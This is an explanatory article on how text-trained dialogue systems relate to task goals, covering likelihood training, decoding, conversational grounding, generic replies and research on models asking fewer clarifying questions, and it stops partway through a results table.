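# Grounding dialogue systems in task goals, beyond training on text

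## What dialogue systems learn from text, and what grounding means

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or writing. Examples include telephone booking lines, voice assistants such as Siri and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text how sentences tend to continue. People usually want something from these systems, such as a flight on the right day or a printer that works again. The task goal is that outcome, stated so that someone can check whether it was achieved. Training on text teaches a model what people tend to say, but researchers disagree about how much that helps it achieve the task goal.

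### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The model gets these numbers from likelihood training: a procedure adjusts its parameters so that it gives the highest possible probability to the text in a corpus, usually one token at a time. Take a conversation c and the reply that followed it, made up of tokens w₁ to w_T. The quantity to raise is

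log p(reply | c) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | c, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T.

The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* expresses the objective as a loss to minimize, which is the average of −log p over all tokens. With natural logarithms, if the corpus continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", the loss at that position is 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53, and the adjustment to the parameters is correspondingly larger. At every position, the model receives the true earlier words, regardless of what it would have produced, a practice called teacher forcing.

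Each term in the sum compares the model's prediction with something a person wrote, and no term depends on whether the reply worked. Suppose a corpus contains two help desk messages, one that fixed a customer's printer and one that led another customer to reinstall the wrong driver. If the messages are equally long and equally predictable, they contribute equally to the loss. The model may well train on the second customer's angry answer too, but that answer is just more text to predict and doesn't change the loss on the message that provoked it.

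Decoding turns a trained model's probabilities into a sentence. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. *Large Language Models* reports that the result is generic and often repetitive. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most probable reply. Suppose "all" has probability 0.44 and its best continuation 0.5, while "the" has 0.33 and its best continuation 0.9. The path through "the" is more probable, at about 0.30 against 0.22, but greedy decoding picks "all" and misses it. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial replies at each step and extending all of them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe greedy decoding as a local maximum and beam search as an approximation to the global one.

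The alternative to searching is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Here the trouble comes from the tail: any single odd word is unlikely, but there are so many odd words that one of them turns up fairly often. Developers therefore usually reshape the distribution first. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and temperature sampling divides every score by a number τ before converting the scores to probabilities:

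p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σᵥ exp(u_v / τ).

At τ = 1, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. It rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely. τ controls how far the output strays from the most likely wording, but it adds no information about the user.

### From continuing text to answering people

A model that has only learned to continue text will sometimes continue a request instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples from early work with GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. When given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are plausible continuations of text on a web page.

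Instruction tuning deals with this by training the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The loss stays the same, except that only the response tokens count towards it. So instruction tuning is still likelihood training, but on more carefully chosen text.

Preference tuning instead uses comparisons between replies. A model writes two replies to the same prompt, a person or another language model picks the better one, and training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Because the judgement is comparative, a false reply can win. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen reply falsely claims that all processed food in bottles is called a "smoothie" in the United States, and the rejected reply is just "Yes". Preference tuning does add an opinion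 of the reply, but in the standard setup the rater judges only the text, before anyone has tried to act on it.

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, which trains them to earn a higher numerical reward. This training uses problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Conversations rarely have an answer that a program can check.

### Two meanings of grounding

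People who think text prediction leaves something out often say that the model lacks grounding, a word with two meanings. Symbol grounding is the link between words and the things they stand for, such as objects, images or database entries. Conversational grounding is the work two partners do during a conversation to make sure they understand each other. *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey by Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, reports that language technology researchers more often mean the first, while cognitive scientists and dialogue theorists typically mean the second.

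*Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves both symbol grounding and conversational grounding. A user asks a system to grab the blue mug on the counter. The system has to connect "blue mug" with something it can perceive, which is symbol grounding. It does so correctly and finds two blue mugs. Better vision wouldn't help it choose between them, because only the user knows which one they meant. So the system asks whether the user means the striped one or the plain round one, the user says the round one, and the system says okay. That exchange is conversational grounding, and it depends on symbol grounding throughout, since the system can't offer the choice unless it can see the difference between the mugs.

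A machine can have one of these problems without the other. A robot that can't tell blue from green has a problem with symbols. A robot that sees both mugs clearly but brings the striped one without saying anything has assumed a shared understanding that it never established.

### How partners build common ground

Common ground is what two people in a conversation know, believe and assume together, and take each other to share. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that older theories of discourse left out an essential step by treating the content of a sentence as added to common ground more or less automatically when a speaker utters the right sentence. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, or may hear "She's sleeping". He may think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case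 Ann wrongly believes that they now share what she meant, and anything she says that relies on it will add to the misunderstanding.

Clark and Schaefer instead treat a contribution to a conversation as something two people complete together, in two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the first partner accepts that evidence. In one of their examples, from a corpus of recorded British conversation, a man asks how much Norman gets off, his partner says "pardon", and he asks again. The partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer argue that the man had not succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it, and that even repeating it did not establish that he had been understood. The answer did, because it showed that his partner had taken the question to be about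 time off. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding, and the two would have needed several turns to clear it up.

Following Clark and Schaefer, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, list types of evidence of understanding from weakest to strongest: continued attention, a relevant next turn, an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition. They compare such evidence to the light in a lift button, which shows the person who pressed it that the call has gone through.

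How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on the purpose of their conversation, which is why grounding and task goals belong in the same discussion. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) state the standard as mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone taking down a book's identification number repeats it aloud, while a nod is enough for someone listening to gossip. A user who only wants coffee may not care which mug arrives, so asking which one is a small nuisance. If one of the mugs holds somebody's paint water, asking is well worth it.

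Checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan hold that partners try to minimise the work they do between them, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener help, because composing a perfect one alone would take longer. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) described how partners repair, expand or replace a noun phrase until both accept it. On that account, "the blue mug" is a good first attempt, provided the listener does their share.

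A grounding act is an utterance that helps speakers establish shared understanding, such as a clarifying question, an acknowledgement or a repair. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that language models produce fewer grounding acts than people do.

### Chat, tasks and the person behind the curtain

In open-ended chat, the partners talk about films or their week, and it is hard to say afterwards whether the conversation succeeded. In task-oriented dialogue, the user wants a particular thing done, so the conversation has a clear end point. The appendix *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, from the same textbook, describes the classical design for task-oriented dialogue. The system uses a frame, which is a form whose slots list what it has to know. Setting an alarm requires a time, and booking a hotel requires dates and a place. The system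 asks questions until it has filled the slots with what the user intends, and then it acts. Modern assistants mix the two kinds of dialogue, often within one conversation, so a designer can't always tell in advance which standard of success applies.

Real tasks are messier than filling in a form. Jurafsky and Martin print part of a phone call between a travel agent and a client in Pittsburgh. When the agent asks which day in May the client wants to travel, the client mentions a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The agent has to work out that people usually arrive the evening before. Later the client learns that the 15th is a Friday and considers staying until Sunday, so the return flight discussed earlier no longer fits. An agent who filled in the form from the client's first statements would have booked the wrong ticket.

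Developers need examples of such conversations before they have a system able to conduct them. They usually collect these with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the system, typically with access to a database of flights or restaurants, while someone else plays the user and often works from a written description of what to obtain. Researchers use the recordings as training text and to study how people talk to a machine. They also know what the user wanted, which ordinary transcripts seldom reveal. But likelihood training on the recordings still rewards a model for matching the wizard's sentences, including those that didn't help the user.

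### Understanding as the ability to get things done

Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, proposed a different measure of language understanding. Under their definition, which they call utilitarian, an agent understands language only when it can use it productively to accomplish goals in its environment. They objected that conventional language tasks score a system against a fixed dataset and so treat language as an end in itself.

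The paper proposes a training environment containing several agents with goals outside language, such as reaching a place, moving an object or passing on a piece of information. The simplest version has two agents. The "parent" already speaks a fixed language, perhaps a simplified English that a programmer has written out as rules. The "child" has a task it can't easily manage alone, and the parent helps only when the child prompts it through language. The child picks up the parent's language because it needs the help. The paper is a short research programme and reports no experimental results.

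Gauthier and Mordatch also claim that the shared world must consist of more than text. They imagine an agent that is carrying a box of eggs and knows the world only through written descriptions. It asks whether there is a table nearby, learns that there is one to its left, and puts the box down. The table is missing a leg, and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but then it would also have had to ask whether the table was solid and whether it was on fire. An agent that could see the table would have had the relevant information without asking.

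The accident in the example could be blamed on poor conversation as easily as on the lack of eyes. The partner answering the questions is omniscient and knows about the eggs, so a cooperative speaker in that position would have mentioned the missing leg. The two claims are also distinct. A booking system that handles only text still produces a result outside the conversation, a reservation that may or may not match what the traveller wanted. Developers can train and test the system on that result without giving it a camera.

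Luck is a harder problem for the definition. A robot that never asks which blue mug the user means will still bring the right one about half the time, and so meet the goal. Elizabeth and colleagues list this among the limits of current evaluation, noting that success at the task is an ambiguous sign that the partners understood each other. Many varied trials would show that the robot is guessing, but a single success can't.

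Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, later argued for a position close to Gauthier and Mordatch's, though he wanted tests in goal-directed games to complement written tests, not replace them. He thought a static dataset can't capture how each act of understanding serves the aim of the whole interaction. As a warning about such games, he repeated an old criticism of SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that conversed impressively about a world of toy blocks. Critics said its designer had stripped that world of everything that makes ordinary life difficult. Success in a game is meaningful only to the extent that the game resembles the situations that matter.

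An opposing view is that text already contains a great deal of information about goals, because so much of it records people pursuing them. Jurafsky and Martin allow that interaction with the world can make models more powerful, but they stress how much a model learns from predicting words alone. The same argument applies to conversation. A model can better predict what the travel agent will say next if it has inferred that the client must be in Seattle by the morning of the 12th, and a large corpus contains many exchanges involving haggling buyers, worried patients and stranded travellers. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, object that language models capture how people talk about the world, not how the world is structured. That objection is stronger for mugs and tables than for goals, since people pursue many of their goals largely by talking.

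## Why predicting likely replies produces generic ones

Around 2015, researchers began training neural networks for open conversation on millions of messages paired with their replies. These sequence-to-sequence models took a message as input and produced a reply one word at a time. The replies were mostly grammatical, but many were "I don't know" or something close to it. These generic replies fit almost any message, so they convey almost no information.

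In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film dialogue. They ranked its candidate replies by average log-probability per token, where scores closer to zero mean more probable replies. The top reply to "what is your name" was "I don't know" at −0.91, just ahead of "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir" and "Oh, my god!". "My name is Robert" scored −1.55, and they had to pick it out by hand from much lower in the list.

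### One generic reply against many specific ones

"I don't know" can rank above every name as a reply to a question asking for someone's name, even though most people answer with a name, because the names divide the probability among them. Suppose that 90% of the replies to this question in some corpus give a name and 2% are "I don't know". If the 90% is spread evenly over 500 names, each name gets 0.18%, and "I don't know" is about eleven times as probable as any of them. Differences in wording ("Robert", "I'm Robert", "My name's Robert") divide the probability further. A search for the single most probable reply will therefore return "I don't know".

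Li and colleagues' scores are consistent with this explanation. The average of −0.91 for "I don't know" corresponds to a probability of about 0.40 per token, and the average of −1.55 for "My name is Robert" to about 0.21. If both replies were five tokens long, "I don't know" would be about 25 times as probable as "My name is Robert". Replies giving 25 different names, each as probable as the one giving "Robert", would together be about as probable as "I don't know".

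The same kind of network worked well for translation. In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) attributed the difference to the number of acceptable answers in each task. If someone writes that they would add *Metropolis* to a list of films, a partner can praise the film, praise its director or ask whether it is based on a book. A translator putting the same sentence into French has one meaning to convey and only a few ways to word it.

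Wu and colleagues divided the log-probability of a reply y to a query x into two parts:

log p(y | x) = log p(S(y) | x) + log p(y | S(y), x),

where S(y) is the set of words in the reply. The first part covers choosing the words and the second covers putting them in order. When a query has K valid replies, the first part has an upper limit that falls as K grows, and the best strategy is to favour words that occur in many of the replies. In the *Metropolis* example, that means avoiding rare words such as "background" and "director". For the second part, they derived that training mostly raises p(y | S(y)), which doesn't contain the query at all. The model learns to arrange common words grammatically, whatever the other person said.

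The derivation relies on rough approximations. For instance, it treats the words of a reply as independent, whereas in a real network the probability of each word depends on the earlier ones. The derivation is therefore more convincing as an explanation of a tendency than as a proof.

### How much to blame the objective, the data and the decoding

Replies become generic when a developer uses likelihood to choose them as well as to train the model. Likelihood training doesn't in itself favour generic replies, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Sampling from such a model, without searching for the best reply, would produce a name 90% of the time in the example above, and the output would be as varied as the corpus.

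Li and colleagues report that the words "I don't know" appear in 0.45% of the sentences in their OpenSubtitles training data, while four stock replies, two of which begin with those words, made up 32% of everything their model generated. The comparison is loose, because the other two replies were "I don't think that is a good idea" and "Oh my god", and the test messages came from a different collection of film scripts. But the frequency of generic replies in the data can't by itself explain a gap of that size.

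A less thorough search also gave more varied replies. Li and colleagues measured variety with distinct-1 and distinct-2, which are the number of different words and the number of different pairs of adjacent words, each divided by the total number of words generated. A system that says "I don't know" three times produces nine words, of which three are different, so its distinct-1 is 0.33. On Twitter conversations, distinct-2 was 0.107 for a beam search that kept 200 partial replies and 0.148 for greedy decoding.

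Li and colleagues considered sampling but rejected it because they thought it better to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly than to add noise to an inadequate one. Sampling does have a drawback. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that although human writing isn't the text a model rates most probable, text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

Decoding doesn't fully explain generic replies, though. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) introduces a measure that involves no search, called Relative Utterance Quantity. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, which tells cooperative speakers to be informative. For each prompt in the training data, the measure compares the model's score for "I don't know" with its score for the reply that actually followed, adjusting both for length. The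 data came from DailyDialog, about 80,000 turns of everyday conversation written for learners of English.

The baseline model scored "I don't know" above the real reply on 71.5% of prompts, although it had trained on those replies. Khayrallah and Sedoc searched over settings such as the learning rate, the size of the vocabulary of word pieces, and label smoothing, which discourages a network from assigning all the probability to one word. The best combination cut the figure to 4.7%. Cleaning the data with an existing filter, which removes utterances that go with many different prompts or replies, helped much less. Without further tuning, the model still favoured "I don't know" on 62.1% of prompts.

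Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that developers should fix the problem in the data or the model, before decoding. That is probably right for a model as badly fitted as their baseline. But a model that matched its corpus perfectly could still rank "I don't know" above every individual name, so a preference for it isn't always an error. Because the test uses training prompts, a good score also partly reflects how well the model has memorized the training replies. Tuning improved people's ratings only slightly. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.5 to 3.8 for coherence and from 2.6 to 2.7 for interestingness, while human replies scored 4.6 and 4.0.

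In the training data, a few generic replies are more probable than any specific one. A poorly fitted model exaggerates this difference, and a search for the most probable reply then picks a generic one nearly every time. The training loss seems to contribute least to the lack of variety. More recent evidence supports this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that further likelihood training has no built-in bias towards too little variety, and can bring a model closer to its target whether the model starts with too little variety or too much.

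### Scoring replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues' remedy was to favour replies that depend on the message. Mutual information measures how much two things depend on each other. For a message S and a reply T, the relevant quantity is

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T).

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply when the model has seen no message. A reply that is common everywhere has a high p(T), which counts against it. A weight λ controls the size of the penalty:

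score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T).

Consider an invented example with the question "What is your name?" and λ = 0.5. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after this question and 0.0045 in general, which gives it a score of −3.91 + 2.70 = −1.21. Suppose "My name is John" has a probability of 0.008 after the question and 0.00002 in general. Its score is −4.83 + 5.41 = 0.58, which is higher. The question makes "I don't know" only about four times as probable as usual, but it makes "My name is John" 400 times as probable. "I don't know" would rank first by probability after the question alone, but any λ above about 0.17 would put "My name is John" first.

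p(T) is also high for ordinary fluent sentences and low for garbled ones, so the penalty can favour bad grammar. In theory, a λ below 1 should prevent this, because a garbled sentence should lose more from a low p(T | S) than it gains from a low p(T). But Li and colleagues found that the model tended to select ungrammatical replies whose p(T | S) was not low enough to rule them out. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, because the opening of a reply largely determines the rest and the bad grammar tended to appear late in long sentences. They called this version MMI-antiLM, for "maximum mutual information" and "anti-language model".

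Their other version, MMI-bidi, uses Bayes' theorem to rewrite the score. After dropping a term that is the same for every reply, it becomes

score(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T).

A second network, trained with the messages and replies swapped, supplies p(S | T), the probability of the message given the reply. The question is much easier to guess from "My name is John" than from "I don't know". But the system can't calculate p(S | T) until it has a complete reply, so it uses beam search to generate a long list of candidates and then reorders them. This achieves little if all the candidates are dull, which Li and colleagues gave as the reason MMI-bidi increased variety less than MMI-antiLM on film dialogue.

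Li and colleagues trained the networks with ordinary likelihood training. Despite the paper's title, they applied both versions of the new score only when choosing a reply, partly so that they could adjust λ without retraining.

The systems were tested on Twitter conversations and scored with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words and phrases in a reply match those in replies people gave. The last row of the table shows an older system that treats replying as phrase-by-phrase translation.

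| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
| Likelihood, greedy decoding | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | .098 | .351 |

Human judges compared pairs of replies to 1,000 messages and favoured MMI-bidi over the beam-search baseline by an average margin of 0.11. However, the judges had instructions to prefer specific replies to generic ones. The result confirms that the replies became more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would rather receive them.

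### Why variety is not usefulness

The phrase-based system had the most varied wording in the table but the lowest BLEU score, and the judges preferred MMI-bidi to it by a margin of 0.29. A system can raise its distinct-2 score by producing unusual nonsense or by rewording the same empty reply. When Li and colleagues added a standard technique for diversifying lists of candidates, they got "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know".

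Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that MMI-bidi really deals with relevance, since it measures how predictable the message is from the reply. They also cite later work in which it didn't always help. Relevance is closer to what a user needs, but a relevant reply can still fail. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a Twitter user asks how long it takes to learn a drill. The baseline replies "I don't even know", and MMI-bidi replies "Like 2 weeks ago!!". The second reply is specific and on topic, and it mentions a length of time, but it doesn't answer the question. For "How old are you?", the candidate replies under mutual information included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long".

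None of these scores depends on what the user wanted. BLEU compares a reply with what other people said, distinct-2 counts word pairs, and Relative Utterance Quantity compares two probabilities. If a customer asks a help desk whether a driver will work with her printer, "Yes, it works with every model since 2019" is specific, relevant and possibly false. "I don't know, but I can check if you give me the model number" starts with the field's best-known generic phrase, but is much more likely to get the printer working. Mutual information doesn't measure that outcome, and Li himself soon moved on to reinforcement learning for chat.

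### Sameness in current models

Current assistants often give very similar answers when many people make the same open-ended request, though they rarely answer everything with "I don't know" and are more likely to say too much than too little. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real users and, for a subset of them, sampled 50 replies per request from each of 25 models. They compared replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts have a similarity of 1, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

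Different models also gave similar replies. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average. When asked for a metaphor involving time, most models compared time to a river. Decoding can't explain much of this similarity, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and discarded only the least probable words.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study lacked a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river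 and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% mentioned a river, a count that doesn't require embeddings. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often people today would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

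### Whether preference tuning is the cause

Jiang and colleagues left the cause of the sameness open. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate replies for preference tuning. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues model the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

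r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model (the model before instruction and preference tuning), and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters reward a reply for being probable. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more probable reply got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model they used. Equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, so some of this apparent bias may reflect real quality.

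Preference tuning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model gives the first 2.5 times the probability of the second. After tuning with γ = 2, the first is 6.25 times as probable as the second, and with γ = 5 it is about 98 times as probable. Among equally good replies, this has the same effect as dividing the temperature by γ. In 2015, the decoder searched for the most probable reply. On this account, preference tuning builds part of that search into the model, so ordinary sampling no longer avoids it.

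Preference tuning could cause a similar problem even if raters don't favor typical replies. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that standard preference tuning, which typically uses a β between 0.01 and 0.1, greatly overrepresents majority opinion. If the base model considers two replies equally likely and 60% of people prefer one of them, a model tuned with a β of 0.1 gives that reply about 98% of the time.

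Much of the narrowing happens before preference tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured four open models after each stage of training. Replies to most requests were already very similar after instruction tuning, and preference tuning increased the similarity only slightly. Most of the similarity scores were above 0.7, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Schaeffer and colleagues found similar scores for different ideas.

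Fortier and colleagues' experiments with base models are stronger evidence. When they prompted Llama 3.1 to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", the answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the answers compared time to a river, and two other base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers. No one had tuned these models on preferences, yet their predictions of what a helpful assistant would say were already narrow. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness comes from pretraining and that tuning reveals and amplifies it. After they fine-tuned the Llama model on one example that compared time to a sandwich, 48% of its answers were still a river. The model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to learn it.

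The study tested only metaphors, on five topics, and didn't examine the pretraining data. Recent web text contains a lot of writing by tuned assistants, so a base model may have learned its narrow idea of an assistant from that writing. That would make it hard to separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier preference tuning.

Comparing base and tuned models also can't settle whether pretraining or tuning makes replies generic. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.26 groups on average, against 3.58 for the tuned version. It concludes that tuning, not pretraining, caused the difference. But the comparison treats instruction tuning and preference tuning as one step, and it groups answers by shared word pairs, so a reworded answer can count as a new one.

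Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured each training stage separately, using the versions of Olmo 3 that its developers released after each one. How much variety each stage removed depended on the training data. A version trained on the written-out reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during instruction tuning and another 4% during preference tuning. A version with more varied instruction data lost 38% and then 23%. Both kept a little over a third of the original variety. Model size also matters. In the older OLMo 2 family, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that instruction tuning narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model more than preference tuning did, while preference tuning narrowed the 13-billion-parameter model more.

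So preference tuning is one cause of the sameness, and often not the largest. Older measures of variety might miss the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues had the reasoning version write stories, the wording varied more than the base model's, but the stories were more alike in meaning. A measure based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

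### Asking for variety

A different prompt can easily recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a method of the same name, in which the user asks for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one reply at a time. Asking for the probabilities may not add much, however. When people rated the variety of jokes on a four-point scale, separate requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The gap was wider for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse.

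Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety just by rewording the request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. They didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

For many tasks, a user is better off with less variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that part of the loss of variety on programming problems came from models no longer producing wrong programs. On one set of short problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs. The stories are harder to judge. Across 16 attempts at a story, the base model produced the equivalent of about seven different stories and the tuned models fewer than three, but a language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.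 *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that such judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them, so human readers might have been less impressed.

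## How assistants presume what they should check

A reply can be specific and well written and still depend on a wrong guess about what the user meant. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes two software agents arranging a meeting from different time zones. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other answers "Confirmed". Both understand the words, but neither asks the short question that would settle which time zone is meant. Researchers have measured how often language models make such assumptions, mainly by counting grounding acts.

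### What counts as a grounding act

A clarifying question checks something the other person has already said. In an online English lesson, a student says they lead their class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question treats the earlier message as understood and asks for more. For example, someone who is leaving for a new job says their friends are upset about it, and a supporter asks whether the person is happy about the job. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. A repair corrects a misunderstanding that has already happened, as when a user tells an assistant that they wanted the program in JavaScript, not Python.

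Clarifying questions and follow-ups are easy to confuse. Shaikh and colleagues, in *Grounding Gaps*, relay a test for telling them apart by putting "OK" in front of the question. "OK, are you happy about the new job?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "OK, do you mean a head girl?" is a clarifying question, and it sounds odd because "OK" accepts the message before the question asks what it meant.

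### A model in the expert's place

In *Grounding Gaps*, first posted in 2023, Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-3.5 take the expert's part in recorded human conversations. They used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people offered emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. Whenever the expert was due to speak, the model received the human transcript up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote the next message. The transcript never included the model's own earlier messages, so the model always had the same history as the expert. GPT-4 labelled the messages, and the table shows the percentage that contained each act.

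| Conversations | Follow-ups (human / GPT-3.5) | Acknowledgements (human / GPT-3.5) | Clarifying questions (human / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

The paper's best-known result is that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, which averages drops of 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. But the rates in the table imply average drops of only about 48% for follow-ups and 76% for acknowledgements, which would lower the overall figure to about 70%. The gap also varies a lot, and in teaching, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-ups as the teachers did.

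The gap in acknowledgements depends partly on the definition, which counts a message only if it does nothing but acknowledge. In one example, GPT-3.5 begins "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gives advice. This message doesn't count, though a person might well feel acknowledged by it.

Counting acts doesn't show whether the model asked at the right moments. For that, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two parties make the same choice with how often they would do so by chance:

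κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of turns on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. In emotional support, if the human and GPT-3.5 had each placed their follow-ups at random, they would have agreed on about 67% of turns, mostly because neither would have asked. The reported κ of 0.12 implies that they agreed on about 71%, which is only slightly better.

Perfect agreement is unlikely, since there is often more than one good moment to ask. When pairs of therapists and counsellors independently wrote the next message in 50 of these conversations, their agreement on follow-ups was κ = 0.36.

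### Does preference tuning discourage questions?

Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference tuning reduces grounding. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with instruction tuning and then preference tuning, saved ten versions during each stage, and ran the emotional support test on all of them. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during instruction tuning. During preference tuning, it fell for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

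They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on human judgements with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which they had used for Mistral, trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that usually uses a second model to score replies. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each act, with κ multiplied by 100 in brackets.

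| Speaker | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.9 (36) | 12.9 (30) | 3.1 (48) |
| Mistral, instruction tuning | 20.0 (18) | 12.1 (27) | 0.5 (12) |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 (15) | 19.1 (19) | 0.9 (10) |
| Llama, no tuning | 15.6 (18) | 15.3 (23) | 3.0 (14) |
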